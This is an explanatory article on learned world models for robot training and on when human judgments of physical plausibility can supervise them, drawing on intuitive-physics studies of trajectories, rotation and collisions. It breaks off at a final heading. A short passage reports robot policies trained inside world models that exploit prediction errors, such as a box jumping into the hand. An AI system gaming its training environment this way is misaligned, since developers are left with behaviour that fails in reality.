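# When human judgments of physical plausibility can supervise learned world models

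## What learned world models are and how human judgments enter their training

A learned world model is a computer system that predicts how a scene will change. Developers train it on recordings, mostly video, from which it learns regularities such as that cups stay on tables, dropped things fall, and a pushed box slides. In a conventional physics simulator, by contrast, a programmer writes in the laws of motion. Many current world models output their predictions as video, so anyone can watch and judge whether the motion looks right. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to train them. How well this works depends on which errors of motion people notice and which they prefer over correct motion.

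### From video generator to world model

The idea is older than the technology. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, trace it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds and try out actions on them first. The same team finds no consensus on what the term covers today. For robotics, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, offer a usable definition: a world model takes the current state of a scene together with an action and predicts the states that follow. In symbols it is a probability distribution,

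$$p(x_{t+1:t+H} \mid x_t,\; a_{t:t+H-1},\; l)$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, the $a$ terms are the robot's actions over the next $H$ steps, and $l$ is an instruction in words. The state can be a list of positions, a compressed internal code or simply a camera image.

If the state is a camera image, the world model is a video generator. Most video generators today start from random noise and remove it in steps until a clip remains, guided by a text prompt and often by a first frame. Such a system can convincingly continue a photograph of a kitchen table, but Hou and colleagues would not count it as a world model for that alone, because a robot needs to predict how its actions will change what happens. Developers therefore adapt video generators to take actions as an input. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) combines a video generator, a world simulator and a model that outputs robot actions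 in one system.

Basic training does not enforce the laws of mechanics. The generator learns to produce clips that resemble its training footage, and web footage rarely captures fine-grained physical constraints, according to *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026). For example, a generated clip of a falling object can have realistic blur and shadows even if the fall takes too long.

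### Why wrong dynamics matter to a robot

Testing robots in the real world is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one evaluation that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of a robot policy, the program that turns camera images into motor commands. A world model can replace the real environment in these tests. The policy receives an image and outputs an action, the world model predicts the next image, that image goes back to the policy, and the loop runs until the task ends. Because each step depends on the previous prediction, an early mistake can make later predictions wrong.

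A planner uses a learned world model to compare actions before the robot takes any. In *Modeling What Changes* (2026), a planner had to push one of three objects to within 5 cm of a goal, and it searched through hundreds of imagined action sequences before every step. It solved every episode when it searched with a perfect simulator, but with either of two learned models it solved none, fewer than random actions did. One of the learned models predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 cm with nothing touching them. That error is at least as large as the 5 cm tolerance, so a plan could succeed in the model while the real object stayed where it was.

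Errors in a world model matter more when a policy is trained inside it, because training favors whatever scores well, including behavior that exploits those errors. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot this way to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. The policy learned a lifting pose that, in the model, made the box jump into the robot's hand. In another rollout, the box slid towards the hand while the hand stayed at a distance. The team ran these exploits on the physical robot, recorded what happened and retrained the model on the recordings. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of extra data, the robot lifted the box in 8 of 10 real attempts. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which a cube attached to the arm even when the grasp missed it.

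Any viewer would notice a teleporting box, but some world model errors produce video that looks normal. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same policies in seven world models and in a reference simulator. In one task, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted that the turn would raise the success rate, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 400 of the 420 predictions understated how much the success rate would change. The baseline world models in *DreamTrue* (2026) also understated failure. They showed completed tasks after failed grasps, and the line fitted to their predictions assigns a success rate of almost 9% to a policy that never succeeds.

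Ma and colleagues grade generated rollouts on a four-level scale. One level is for clips that are visually stable and show an arm that generally follows its commands, but end in the wrong outcome. A person who sees only the clip can judge whether the motion could happen, but even with perfect knowledge of physics they couldn't tell whether it would have happened after that particular command.

### Where human judgments enter

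A *plausibility judgment* is a person's assessment of whether a motion looks physically possible or natural. It may be a yes or no, a rating, or a choice between two clips. Developers use such judgments in three places, and *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses them in all three.

They began by ranking models. Sixty-five voters cast 8,336 votes on clips from 14 video generators. A vote consisted of eight labels, five of them yes-or-no answers about physics: whether objects moved without a force, whether solids deformed strangely, whether liquids flowed unnaturally, whether things passed through each other, and whether anything defied gravity. The team then turned the votes into comparisons between pairs of models and fitted the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to get a ranking out of pairwise choices. It gives each competitor a score $s$ and makes the probability of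 preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that people choose each clip half the time. If A leads by one point, people choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. A 60% preference for A implies a lead of 0.41. The scores summarise only people's choices, so if people prefer the clip with the wrong physics, that clip gets the higher score.

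Human votes are expensive and new generators appear every few months, which is the reason for the second use, training an automatic judge. A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgments to score new outputs, so that a generator can then learn to produce high-scoring ones. When the data are choices between clips, the usual method takes the formula above and adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. For a preferred clip $y^+$ and a rejected clip $y^-$ made from the same prompt $x$, training minimises

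$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

A judge can also learn directly from yes-or-no labels, as the one in *WorldModelBench* did. Its error rate in predicting the human labels was 9.9% lower than that of GPT-4o, a much larger general model. On average, it gave 13 of the 14 generators slightly higher total scores than people did, but it ranked the generators in almost the same order.

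In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a more specialised judge for robot video. Four annotators with robotics experience rated about 2,000 generated clips on six physical criteria, such as whether an object moved only after valid contact, and on whether the clip followed its instruction. A language model then wrote a reason for each violation they had marked. If the model could not find a reason, the annotators looked again, and they discarded reasons that proved wrong. More than 12,000 ratings remained. This procedure guards well against false alarms, but it has no step for catching violations that the annotators missed, so those stay in the training data as examples of good physics.

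The third use makes the judge's score the training target for a generator. Li, Fang and colleagues took the difference between the probabilities that their judge gave to the answers "no" and "yes", and used its gradient to adjust an open video generator. They offer thin evidence of improvement, a set of example clips that flicker less and follow the prompt better. NVIDIA's developers took the same approach with a production world model. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports training Cosmos-Predict2.5 for 256 steps against a reward model that scores text alignment, motion quality and visual quality. The scores rose, and people who compared clips from before and after also preferred the new version. The human comparison is a useful check, but it relies on the same kind of opinion that the reward model imitates, so an error that people like would pass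 both. Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on raters' choices, but they still depend on raters just as much.

### Detected, missed and preferred errors

Measuring how good people's judgments are requires clips whose physics is known. *Correct motion* obeys the physical law that applies to the scene, and *anomalous motion* breaks that law, either because an experimenter altered the clip or because a video generator produced the error. Researchers can show people both kinds of clip, ask whether each looks realistic, and compare the approval rates.

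An error is *detected* if people approve the faulty clips less often than the correct ones, *missed* if they approve both about equally often, and *preferred* if they approve the faulty clips more often. Unrealistically slow motion is a plausible example of a preferred error in ordinary practice. According to Li, Gu and colleagues, annotators who compare clips with very different amounts of motion tend to favour slow-motion clips without visible artefacts, whatever speed the scene calls for.

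*Youden's J* puts the comparison into one number, the share of correct clips that people judge realistic minus the share of faulty clips that they judge realistic. Suppose raters approve 80% of the correct clips and 50% of the faulty ones. Then

$$J = 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3.$$

A perfect rater would have a J of 1. If raters approve 80% of both the correct and the faulty clips, J is zero and their answers carry no information about that error. If they approve 60% of the correct clips and 75% of the faulty ones, J is −0.15, and a developer would do better to reverse their verdicts.

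Accuracy can hide a rater's failure to detect errors. In a set of 90 correct clips and 10 faulty ones, a rater who approves everything is right 90% of the time but has a J of zero. Averaging J across kinds of error can also mislead. If J is 0.5 for one kind and −0.3 for another, and both are equally common, the average is 0.1, which looks like a weak but usable signal. A reward model trained on those answers could learn to penalize the first kind of error and reward the second.

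### Random and systematic error

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to add more of them, which works if their mistakes are random. If 25 people independently compare a correct clip with a faulty one, and each has a 60% chance of picking the correct clip, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. With 101 people, it will be right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose each rater has a 40% chance of picking the correct clip, because the faulty motion looks slightly more natural to most people. A majority of 25 raters is then right about 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time, so adding raters makes the wrong answer nearly certain. Under the pairwise formula, the correct clip's score settles at 0.41 below the faulty clip's, and more votes only make that estimate more precise. If raters miss the error, each has a 50% chance of picking the correct clip, and so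 does a majority of any odd number of raters.

Agreement between raters, the most common check on quality, does not show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two independent raters who are each right with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is the same for $p = 0.6$ as for $p = 0.4$. Li, Fang and colleagues found 70% agreement when they converted their votes into pairwise comparisons. Under this simple model, raters who are right 82% of the time would agree that often, but so would raters who are right 18% of the time. The same caution applies to *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), in which two annotators agreed on 86% to 95% of 761 generated robot clips, depending on the type of violation. Both annotators are unlikely to be wrong about whether a robot arm passes through a table, but only a measurement or a clip with known physics could show whether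 they are right about a fall that lasts a fifth too long.

### The mechanics behind the test scenes

Following the experiments requires only a few ideas from school physics. The first is inertia. A moving object with no net force on it continues at the same speed in a straight line, even if it was moving along a curve earlier.

When air resistance is small, an object falling near the Earth's surface speeds up by about 9.8 metres per second every second, regardless of its mass. The distance fallen from rest is $h = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, so a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds and a four-metre fall takes twice as long. A thrown ball keeps its horizontal speed because gravity pulls only downward, so its path is a parabola.

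Energy can change form, from height into speed and back, and some of it turns into heat and sound, but the total stays fixed, so a dropped ball cannot bounce higher than the point it fell from. Momentum, mass times velocity, also stays fixed in total when objects collide and no outside force interferes. A billiard ball that strikes an equal ball head-on nearly stops, and the other leaves with nearly the same velocity. A generator can break this rule by making the struck ball leave too fast, without any of the gross faults on the list that the *WorldModelBench* voters used. Both balls stay solid, nothing floats, and the struck ball has a visible reason to move.

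Rotation is harder because the path of an object's centre doesn't fully describe its motion. How an object turns also depends on how its mass is distributed. When a solid ball and a thin hoop are released together and roll down the same ramp without slipping, the ball reaches the bottom first, whatever their sizes and weights. The ball's centre accelerates at 5/7 of the rate of frictionless sliding and the hoop's at 1/2, because the hoop's mass is all at the rim and a larger share of its energy goes into spinning.

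## What people predict when asked to draw or choose a path

A rater who watches a generated clip of a rolling ball expects the ball to follow a certain path. If that expectation is wrong, correct motion may look odd and faulty motion natural, and raters could come to prefer the error. Psychologists have long studied such expectations with pencil and paper. They show people a drawing of an object about to leave a tube, a hand or a string, and ask them to draw its path or pick it from several. Wrong answers are common even among university students, and many people give the same ones.

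### The curved tube, the dropped ball and the cut pendulum

The best-known problem shows a ball shooting through a curved tube that lies flat on a table. After leaving the tube, the ball rolls straight in the direction it was heading at the exit, because the wall no longer bends its path. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) gave university students problems of this kind in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*. Over half showed striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses. For a coiled tube, 51% predicted that the ball would keep curving after it left the tube.

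Such answers suggest an *impetus belief*, the belief that a moving object carries an inner force that keeps it on its earlier path, even a curved one, until the force fades. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-aged children were more likely to draw a curve, so errors did not simply decline with age.

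People make a different mistake about a ball that someone drops while walking. The ball keeps the walker's forward speed as it falls. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a ball dropped from one metre lands about 60 cm ahead of the point of release, beside the walker. Many people think it lands directly below the point of release, an error that McCloskey, Washburn and Felch named the straight-down belief in 1983. *Naive Theories of Motion* (McCloskey, 1983) describes a version with a ball dropped from a moving aeroplane, in which 36% of people made this error.

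Young children expect objects to fall straight down in more situations than older children do. In *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985) asked children where a ball would land if it rolled off a table and where it would land if it fell from a moving model train. Preschoolers and kindergartners generally expected it to fall straight down in both cases. Older children were more aware that the ball from the table would keep moving forward.

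In the pendulum problem, people predict how the weight of a swinging pendulum will move after someone cuts the string. The correct path depends on the moment of the cut. At the lowest point, the weight is moving horizontally, so it falls along a parabola. At the end of a swing, the weight is still for an instant, so it drops straight down. Caramazza, McCloskey and Green reported in 1981 that 75% of their college students got the problem wrong. About a third of participants thought the weight would follow a parabola after a cut at the end of the swing, as if it still had some sideways speed. Another common error was to predict that the weight would continue along its old arc for a while and then drop straight down.

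### The speed and shape of a throw

People also misjudge how the speed of an object changes. A thrown ball is fastest when it leaves the hand, at least until it falls below the height of release. Without air resistance, a ball thrown at 20 metres per second and at 45 degrees to the ground keeps a horizontal speed of about 14 metres per second throughout its flight, while its upward speed falls from about 14 to zero at the top. The ball therefore slows from 20 to about 14 metres per second on the way up and returns to 20 when it falls back to the height of release.

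Hecht and Bertamini (2000), in *Understanding Projectile Acceleration*, tested whether people know this. In their Experiment 1, 176 American undergraduates saw a drawing of a stick figure throwing a ball to another, with the flight path shown as either a shallow arc or a straight line. The students marked the point where the ball would be fastest and then chose a description of how its speed changed. 47% chose a description in which the ball speeds up after release. Most of them thought it speeds up and then slows down, and the rest thought it speeds up all the way. Only 32% of the students who saw the arc chose the right answer, that the ball slows down and then speeds up.

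Horizontal speed stays constant or, with air resistance, falls, so the result would remain unexplained even if some students were thinking only of horizontal speed.

Experiment 3 repeated the test in England. In its first part, 40% of 48 students gave answers in which the ball sped up after release, although most were taking a degree in sports studies. Students who regularly played ball sports answered much like the others, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. In the second part, 84 psychology students answered the question about speed before they saw any drawing, so the picture could not have suggested the error. Of these, 54% thought the ball speeds up and then slows down, and another 7% thought it speeds up throughout. Across the three groups, 153 of 308 students answered that the ball gained speed after release.

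Students' marks for the fastest point averaged near the middle of the flight, but in the last group they formed separate clusters near the thrower, the middle and the catcher. The average therefore does not mean that a typical student thought the ball was fastest near the middle.

In Experiment 2, Hecht and Bertamini tested whether their drawn paths had looked so strange that students imagined an extra force at work. They asked 96 other students to rate the shapes of 12 flight paths from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 10 (very natural). The parabola, which is the correct shape, and half a sine wave both scored well, and a circular arc scored only slightly lower. Another path came from a 1577 gunnery diagram by Paulus Puchner, in which a cannonball climbs in a straight line, turns through part of a circle and drops vertically. The students rated it about as natural as a hyperbola and more natural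 than a path made of two straight lines. Stretching the first half of several curves and squeezing the second half made no reliable difference to the ratings overall.

Some of this tolerance is reasonable. A sine arch and a parabola of the same width and height never differ by more than about 6% of that height, so few people could tell them apart in a small drawing. Air resistance also makes the second half of a throw steeper than the first. Puchner's path is a better test because no ordinary throw rises in a straight line and ends in a vertical drop. The students still rated it well above impossible.

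### What the errors mean

McCloskey argued that these mistakes come from a coherent theory that resembles medieval physics. It holds that setting an object in motion gives it an impetus, which keeps it moving and gradually runs out. He asked 13 people to think aloud while they solved motion problems, interviewed them at length about their answers, and concluded that 11 of them held such a theory.

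Impetus theory fits the curved-tube error, since a ball that had acquired a curved impetus in the tube would keep curving for a while outside it. It does not explain why some people expect a ball dropped by a walker to fall straight down, because an impetus from the walker would carry the ball forward. The theory can cover both errors only with an extra rule, for example that an object gets no impetus from being carried. This rule has some support, because it would explain why older children improve on the problem of a ball that rolls off a table under its own motion. But a pendulum weight is also a passive object on the end of a string, and people who expect it to continue along its arc after the string is cut do seem to credit it with impetus.

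A narrower explanation is that people ignore the inertia an object gets from its carrier. This accounts for the walker, the aeroplane and the model train without extra rules, but it does not explain why people expect a ball to curve after leaving a tube or a thrown ball to speed up.

Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, included a problem about a rocket that drifts sideways through space and then fires its engine at right angles to the drift. The rocket should keep its sideways speed while it gains speed in the new direction, which again gives a parabola. People with little physics training drew the right path in only 5 of 45 attempts. The typical mistake was to drop the sideways motion and draw the rocket moving straight in the direction of the thrust. Nothing was carrying the rocket, so people must sometimes neglect earlier motion for some reason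 other than the object having been carried.

An impetus can only run down after release, so it cannot explain the belief that a thrown ball speeds up in flight. Hecht and Bertamini suggested instead that people project the thrower's effort onto the ball, imagining that it keeps speeding up after release as it did in the thrower's hand. People may likewise imagine that the ball starts slowing down before it reaches the catcher's hands, which would account for the popular answer that it speeds up and then slows down. Hecht and Bertamini called the idea speculative. It does not clearly explain why some students put the fastest point halfway to the catcher, and it does not obviously apply to a ball in a tube.

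Physics students whom John Clement interviewed for a 1982 study spoke of a force "building up" in a moving object as well as "dying out". A defender of the impetus theory could likewise reply that impetus may grow as well as fade, but the theory would then no longer predict whether a thrown ball will seem to speed up or slow down.

The psychologist Peter White rejects impetus as the explanation but also starts from bodily experience. He argues that people learn about forces by pushing, pulling and throwing things, and so expect an object to keep some properties of the action that moved it. Someone who whirls a ball on a string moves it in a circle, so they expect it to keep circling after the string breaks. This extends the idea of projected effort to curved paths. The straight-down belief is harder to explain this way, because people should then expect a ball dropped by a walker to keep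 the walker's forward motion.

*Curvilinear impetus bias*, a thesis on balls and people leaving a spiral tube, traces the error to a confusion between living and lifeless things. A person who runs out of a spiral can keep turning, and students may expect the same of a ball. Physics teachers knew that the ball would go straight but wrongly expected people to do so as well. This explanation fits errors about the tube better than errors about a dropped ball, because a living thing would have no reason to lose its forward motion when dropped either.

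All these accounts assume that a person's errors come from some settled idea. Cooke and Breedin tested that assumption by giving 60 people 12 problems (four situations in three versions each) and asking them to explain every answer in writing. The versions differed in details that should not matter to anyone with a general theory of motion, such as which way the tube pointed on the page. Only three people gave the same kind of mistaken explanation in all versions of at least two situations. All three referred to impetus, but they also made other kinds of error. By the same standard, 11 people were consistently Newtonian. About half of the 83 impetus explanations people wrote accompanied a correct path, so these explanations did not reliably go with wrong paths either.

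This is strong evidence against the idea that most people apply an impetus theory everywhere. It is weaker evidence against scattered impetus beliefs, because almost half of the written explanations were vague, left out a critical factor or merely repeated the problem. McCloskey's long interviews may have brought out beliefs that people left out of such short answers, or his questions may have led people towards those beliefs. A second experiment by Cooke and Breedin does not depend on explanations. Among people with little physics training who drew their answers, 65% drew a correct path when the exit of the standard tube pointed up the page, and 88% did when it pointed down. The tube was lying flat in both versions, so its orientation should have made no difference.

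Cooke and Breedin concluded that people construct their answers on the spot, from details of the problem and whatever knowledge it brings to mind. That knowledge could still include impetus, as a rule of thumb that people use for only some problems. The rule often works. For example, a box pushed across a floor slides a short way and stops, and someone who believes that a push runs out can predict this without thinking about friction. According to White, between 30% and 50% of people in studies of this sort answer in line with impetus. The rule-of-thumb account fits the inconsistency that Cooke and Breedin found, but it is hard to refute unless its supporters can say in advance which problems will trigger the rule.

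Answers constructed on the spot can still follow a pattern. In *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data*, Segado, Adair and colleagues (2025) analysed about 10,000 students' answers to the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice mechanics test whose wrong options reflect common mistakes. Apart from overall ability, they found 13 dimensions along which particular wrong answers tended to occur together. The two they discussed in detail matched known misconceptions. If raters shared errors of this kind when judging video, adding more raters would not average them out.

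### Drawing a path and recognising one

A rater does not have to produce a path, only to judge one, and that may be easier. In their first experiment, Cooke and Breedin asked half of the participants to draw each path and the other half to choose it from four drawings or animations. The people with little physics training had these success rates:

| Problem | Drew the correct path | Chose the correct path from four |
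|---|---|---|
| Ball leaving a curved tube | 87% | 87% |
| Ball rolling off a cliff | 40% | 69% |
| Weight cut from a pendulum | 24% | 67% |
| Rocket firing its engine | 11% | 22% |

Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so some of the advantage of choosing could be luck. If everyone who would have drawn the pendulum path wrongly had guessed instead, the success rate would have risen from 24% to about 43%. People achieved 67%, so many of them must have recognised a path that they could not have drawn. On the rocket problem they did no better than guessing. The tube results also give reason for caution about the famous 51%, because here even people with little training rarely predicted a curved path.

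The second experiment offered only two options, the correct path and a common wrong one. People with little training were right 75% of the time when they chose a path and 58% when they drew one. If those who would have drawn the wrong path had guessed instead, accuracy could have risen from 58% to 79%, so this result is not good evidence that people recognize the correct path when they see it. It does suggest that many were not firmly convinced of the common mistake, since they could have chosen it.

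People also predict paths more accurately in familiar situations. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander found in 1986 that people made fewer errors when the tube was a coiled garden hose with water running through it. The physics is the same, but many people have seen water leave a hose.

Results from physical tasks are mixed. McCloskey and Kohl asked people to push a puck through a curved tube, and 25% pushed it in a way that fitted a belief in curved impetus. Hecht and Bertamini describe a study in which children on a moving conveyor belt had to drop an object onto a target on the ground. The children first released it directly above the target, as the straight-down belief would suggest, but soon learned to let go earlier. In a much older experiment, adults who threw a ball at a target five metres away gradually settled on launch angles near 45 degrees, which they had not known beforehand were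 the most efficient. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* attributes such discrepancies to the task a person performs rather than the physical principle involved.

A drawn path is good evidence of what a person believes and would say about motion, but much weaker evidence of what the same person would accept when watching the motion on a screen. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults were better at picking out the natural path in the curved-tube problem when they saw it as an ongoing event than when they saw only still pictures.

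## What people accept when they watch the motion

In the 1985 tube experiments by Kaiser and colleagues, seeing the ball move made adults less likely to choose a curved path. With still pictures, women chose a curve more often than any other path, and some men also preferred a path that fits an impetus belief. With the ball in motion, no man preferred such a path, although some women still chose a curve. Physics lessons did not explain the difference between men and women. Fifth-grade boys and girls did not differ, and their preferences resembled those of adult men.

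Seeing the motion helped adults judge it, but their choices among the still pictures did not improve when the experimenters told them to imagine the event.

People can recognise the right path when they watch the motion, even if they would have drawn the wrong one. In *Human-Display Interactions*, Kaiser and Proffitt (1987) report that adults and fifth-graders who had predicted a curved exit recognised the straight path in a moving display, but not in a diagram. They describe a similar result for falling objects from Shanon (1976), in which people who believed that things fall at a constant speed still picked a display with an accelerating object as the best example of free fall.

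### Mistaken predictions set in motion

Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, compared how people reason about several of the classic problems with how they judge animations of them. When reasoning, people made the familiar mistakes. When they watched animations of those mistakes, they generally called them anomalous and picked the natural motion as correct. The same seems true of the straight-down belief. According to *Infants Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, adults find the fall of an object dropped from a moving carrier natural only if it follows a parabola.

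The pendulum problem suggests why watching helps. When asked on paper what happens if the string is cut at the end of the swing, most people who answer wrongly predict that the weight will follow a parabola, yet they would know that a stationary object falls straight down when released. Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, argue that people make this mistake because they have trouble working out from a drawing how the weight is moving when the string is cut. An animation shows the weight swing up and stop, so viewers don't have to work this out. If the weight then moves sideways, they can see that something is wrong.

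Researchers at the University of California, San Diego repeated the pendulum experiment in the *Animation Project* and varied the order of the tasks. People ranked five possible outcomes by how natural they were, for a cut at the end of the swing or at the lowest point. Those who began with diagrams tended to answer wrongly, then correctly once they saw the animations. Those who began with the animations tended to answer correctly, but switched to the wrong answers when they got the same questions on a diagram immediately afterwards.

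Watching the motion therefore corrected people's judgment of the clip but not their belief about the physics. This is mostly good news for anyone who collects plausibility judgments, since raters can be right about a clip even if they would fail a written test on the same physics. But the questions need care, because raters may fall back on the mistaken belief if a form asks them what should have happened or has them judge from a few extracted frames.

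### Events with one relevant property

Watching does not help with every kind of motion. Proffitt and Gilden (1989), in *Understanding natural dynamics*, proposed that people can effectively use only one salient property of an event when they judge its physics. They do well if that property is enough for the right answer and badly if they have to combine several.

This account divides events into two classes. In *particle motion*, only the path of an object's centre of mass matters. In *extended-body motion*, rotation, shape or the distribution of mass matters as well. The same object can undergo both. If someone drops a spinning top, its centre falls exactly as it would without the spin, so this is particle motion. If the top stands on a pedestal, gravity tends to tip it about the point of contact. This is extended-body motion, because the top falls over unless it is spinning, in which case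 its axis moves slowly sideways in a circle.

Proffitt and Kaiser describe a direct test with an animated satellite. The satellite consisted entirely of solar panels and spun in empty space while the panels opened or closed. The relevant law is the conservation of angular momentum,

$$L = I\omega,$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of spin and $I$ is the moment of inertia, which grows as mass moves away from the axis. With no outside force to twist the satellite, $L$ stays fixed. If opening the panels doubles $I$, a satellite that was turning 20 times a minute must slow to 10. Skaters use the same effect when they pull in their arms to spin faster.

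Viewers saw several outcomes and judged whether each resulted naturally from the change in shape or needed an unseen force. When the panels opened, they gave the following verdicts.

| Spin after the panels open | Physics | Viewers' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Slows by the right amount | Correct | Natural |
| Slows by a wrong amount (two versions) | Wrong | Natural |
| Does not change | Wrong | Natural |
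| Speeds up | Wrong | Natural |
| Stops | Wrong | Unnatural |
| Stops and reverses | Wrong | Unnatural |

The viewers found all the accepted outcomes equally natural, so Youden's J was about zero for each wrong one. The physical errors in those wrong outcomes are large. If $I$ doubles and the spin rises from 20 to 30 turns a minute, angular momentum triples with nothing to supply the increase. Closing the panels gave equivalent results. People evidently knew that opening panels should not stop or reverse a spinning object, but they had no usable expectation about whether it should speed up or slow down.

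Kaiser found in 1990 that people distinguish rates of spin almost as well as they distinguish speeds along a line, so trouble seeing rotation is not the reason. Proffitt and Kaiser suggest instead that the visual system uses rotation to work out an object's shape, leaving only the movement of the whole object for judgments about forces. They base this on how people see a rolling wheel. When a wheel rolls through a dark room with a single light on its rim, the light traces a series of arches, and that is what people see. With a second light on the opposite side of the rim, people see two lights circling a centre that moves in a straight line, although each light still traces arches.

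In *Understanding wheel dynamics* (Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan, 1990), undergraduates also made serious errors in judging real wheels, both when they reasoned about them and when they watched them move.

A problem about water level shows that some events with two relevant properties become easy to judge when people watch them. A toy boat carrying a heavy bolt floats in a fish tank. If someone drops the bolt from the boat into the water, the level ends up lower than before, because the bolt displaces its own weight of water in the boat but only its own volume on the bottom. A 78-gram steel bolt has a volume of about 10 cubic centimetres, so it displaces 78 cubic centimetres of water in the boat and about 10 after it sinks. University students performed at chance when asked whether the level would end up higher, lower or the same, and most of those who got it wrong thought it would stay the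 same.

The experimenters then built a tank whose water level they could secretly raise or lower at the moment the bolt went in. Students watched pairs of events and judged whether anyone had interfered. They now picked the natural event as correct, and the outcome that students usually predict looked contrived, even funny. The demonstration let them consider one property at a time. They first saw how much the boat rose without the heavy bolt, and then how small the bolt was as it entered the water. The satellite problem can't be split this way, because the satellite's shape and spin change together.

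The explanation is appealing, but it makes the account harder to test. If the number of properties depends on how an event unfolds in time, researchers have to decide how viewers will divide up the event before predicting whether viewers will judge it well. Proffitt and Gilden also allow that people misjudge simple events when they mistake them for complicated ones, so an error about particle motion is not necessarily a counterexample. The account is most useful for identifying doubtful cases in advance, such as tumbling boxes, spinning tools and anything that changes shape while it turns.

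### Collisions and the weight of the balls

People notice when some collisions are wrong, even though the outcome of a collision depends on masses they can't see. Kaiser and Proffitt (1984), in *The development of sensitivity to causally relevant dynamic information*, showed videotapes of four natural collisions and four anomalous ones, which did not conserve momentum, to 20 adults and to 20 children in each of three school grades, starting with kindergarten. Even the children could tell the two kinds apart, and both children and adults did better with the moving scenes than with stills from the same scenes.

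*Observers' sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions* (Kaiser and Proffitt, 1987) later measured this sensitivity over a range of anomalies and found that adults could distinguish correct from anomalous collisions, both with and without friction. Few people have watched objects collide without friction, so the adults' skill did not depend on having seen that kind of scene before.

One explanation for this skill is that people perceive the laws of mechanics in the motion itself. The psychologist Sverker Runeson pointed out in 1977 that the speeds in a collision are enough to determine the ratio of the masses. If $u$ is a ball's velocity before the collision and $v$ its velocity after, the conservation of momentum gives

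$$\frac{m_1}{m_2} = \frac{v_2 - u_2}{u_1 - v_1}.$$

Everything on the right side of the relation is visible, so a viewer who used it could tell which ball was heavier and by how much.

Todd and Warren (1982) showed people head-on collisions between two balls. When both balls were moving beforehand, people picked the heavier one at least 89% of the time. But when one ball started at rest, they did worse in a way the equation does not explain. Gilden (1991), in *On the Origins of Dynamical Awareness*, argues that viewers use two rules of thumb and do not track momentum at all. One rule is that the ball moving faster after the collision is lighter. The other is that a ball that bounces back is lighter than the ball it hit.

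The two rules often agree with the physics and with each other. In the examples below, the collisions are head-on and lose no energy, and the incoming ball hits a stationary ball at a speed of 1.

| Mass of incoming ball (struck ball = 1) | Incoming ball afterwards | Struck ball afterwards | Lighter ball by the speed rule | Lighter ball by the rebound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Forward at 0.50 | Forward at 1.50 | Struck (right) | No rebound |
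| 0.7 | Back at 0.18 | Forward at 0.82 | Struck (wrong) | Incoming (right) |
| 0.2 | Back at 0.67 | Forward at 0.33 | Incoming (right) | Incoming (right) |

In collisions of this type, the rules conflict whenever the incoming ball has between one-third and all of the struck ball's mass. In experiments by Gilden and Proffitt (1989), people's accuracy fell to chance in these cases. Everyone thought that one ball was much heavier than the other, but they disagreed about which, so they were not guessing out of uncertainty. Averaging their answers could therefore suggest that the balls weighed about the same, even though nobody thought so.

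Two further findings count against the idea that people use Runeson's equation. Gilden and Proffitt varied how far off-centre the collisions were, which changes the balls' speeds afterwards but not their masses. People's estimates of the mass ratio changed with the speeds. People also became more accurate when the experimenters hid the incoming ball's approach, at least in collisions they could already judge reliably. If they were using the equation, hiding the approach should have made them less accurate, because the equation requires the approach speed.

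The collision studies are easier to reconcile once we notice that they asked different questions. Kaiser and Proffitt asked whether a collision was natural, while Gilden and Proffitt asked which ball was heavier. A viewer could notice that a struck ball leaves far too fast without being able to judge its mass. But the two questions are connected, because a viewer who does not know the masses can explain away many faults. Suppose a ball arrives at 1 metre per second and stops dead, and the ball it hit leaves at 2 metres per second. Momentum is conserved if the struck ball has half the mass of the other, but the total kinetic energy has doubled, so the collision is impossible without a hidden source of energy. A viewer who follows the speed rule would correctly conclude that the struck ball was lighter, and could miss the fault.

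The choice of test clips therefore matters. If two billiard balls look identical, raters can reasonably expect equal masses, so a wrong speed is harder to justify. If a generated clip shows a metal cylinder hitting a painted block of unknown material, even a physicist might have to accept a wide range of outcomes.

### A thrown ball that speeds up

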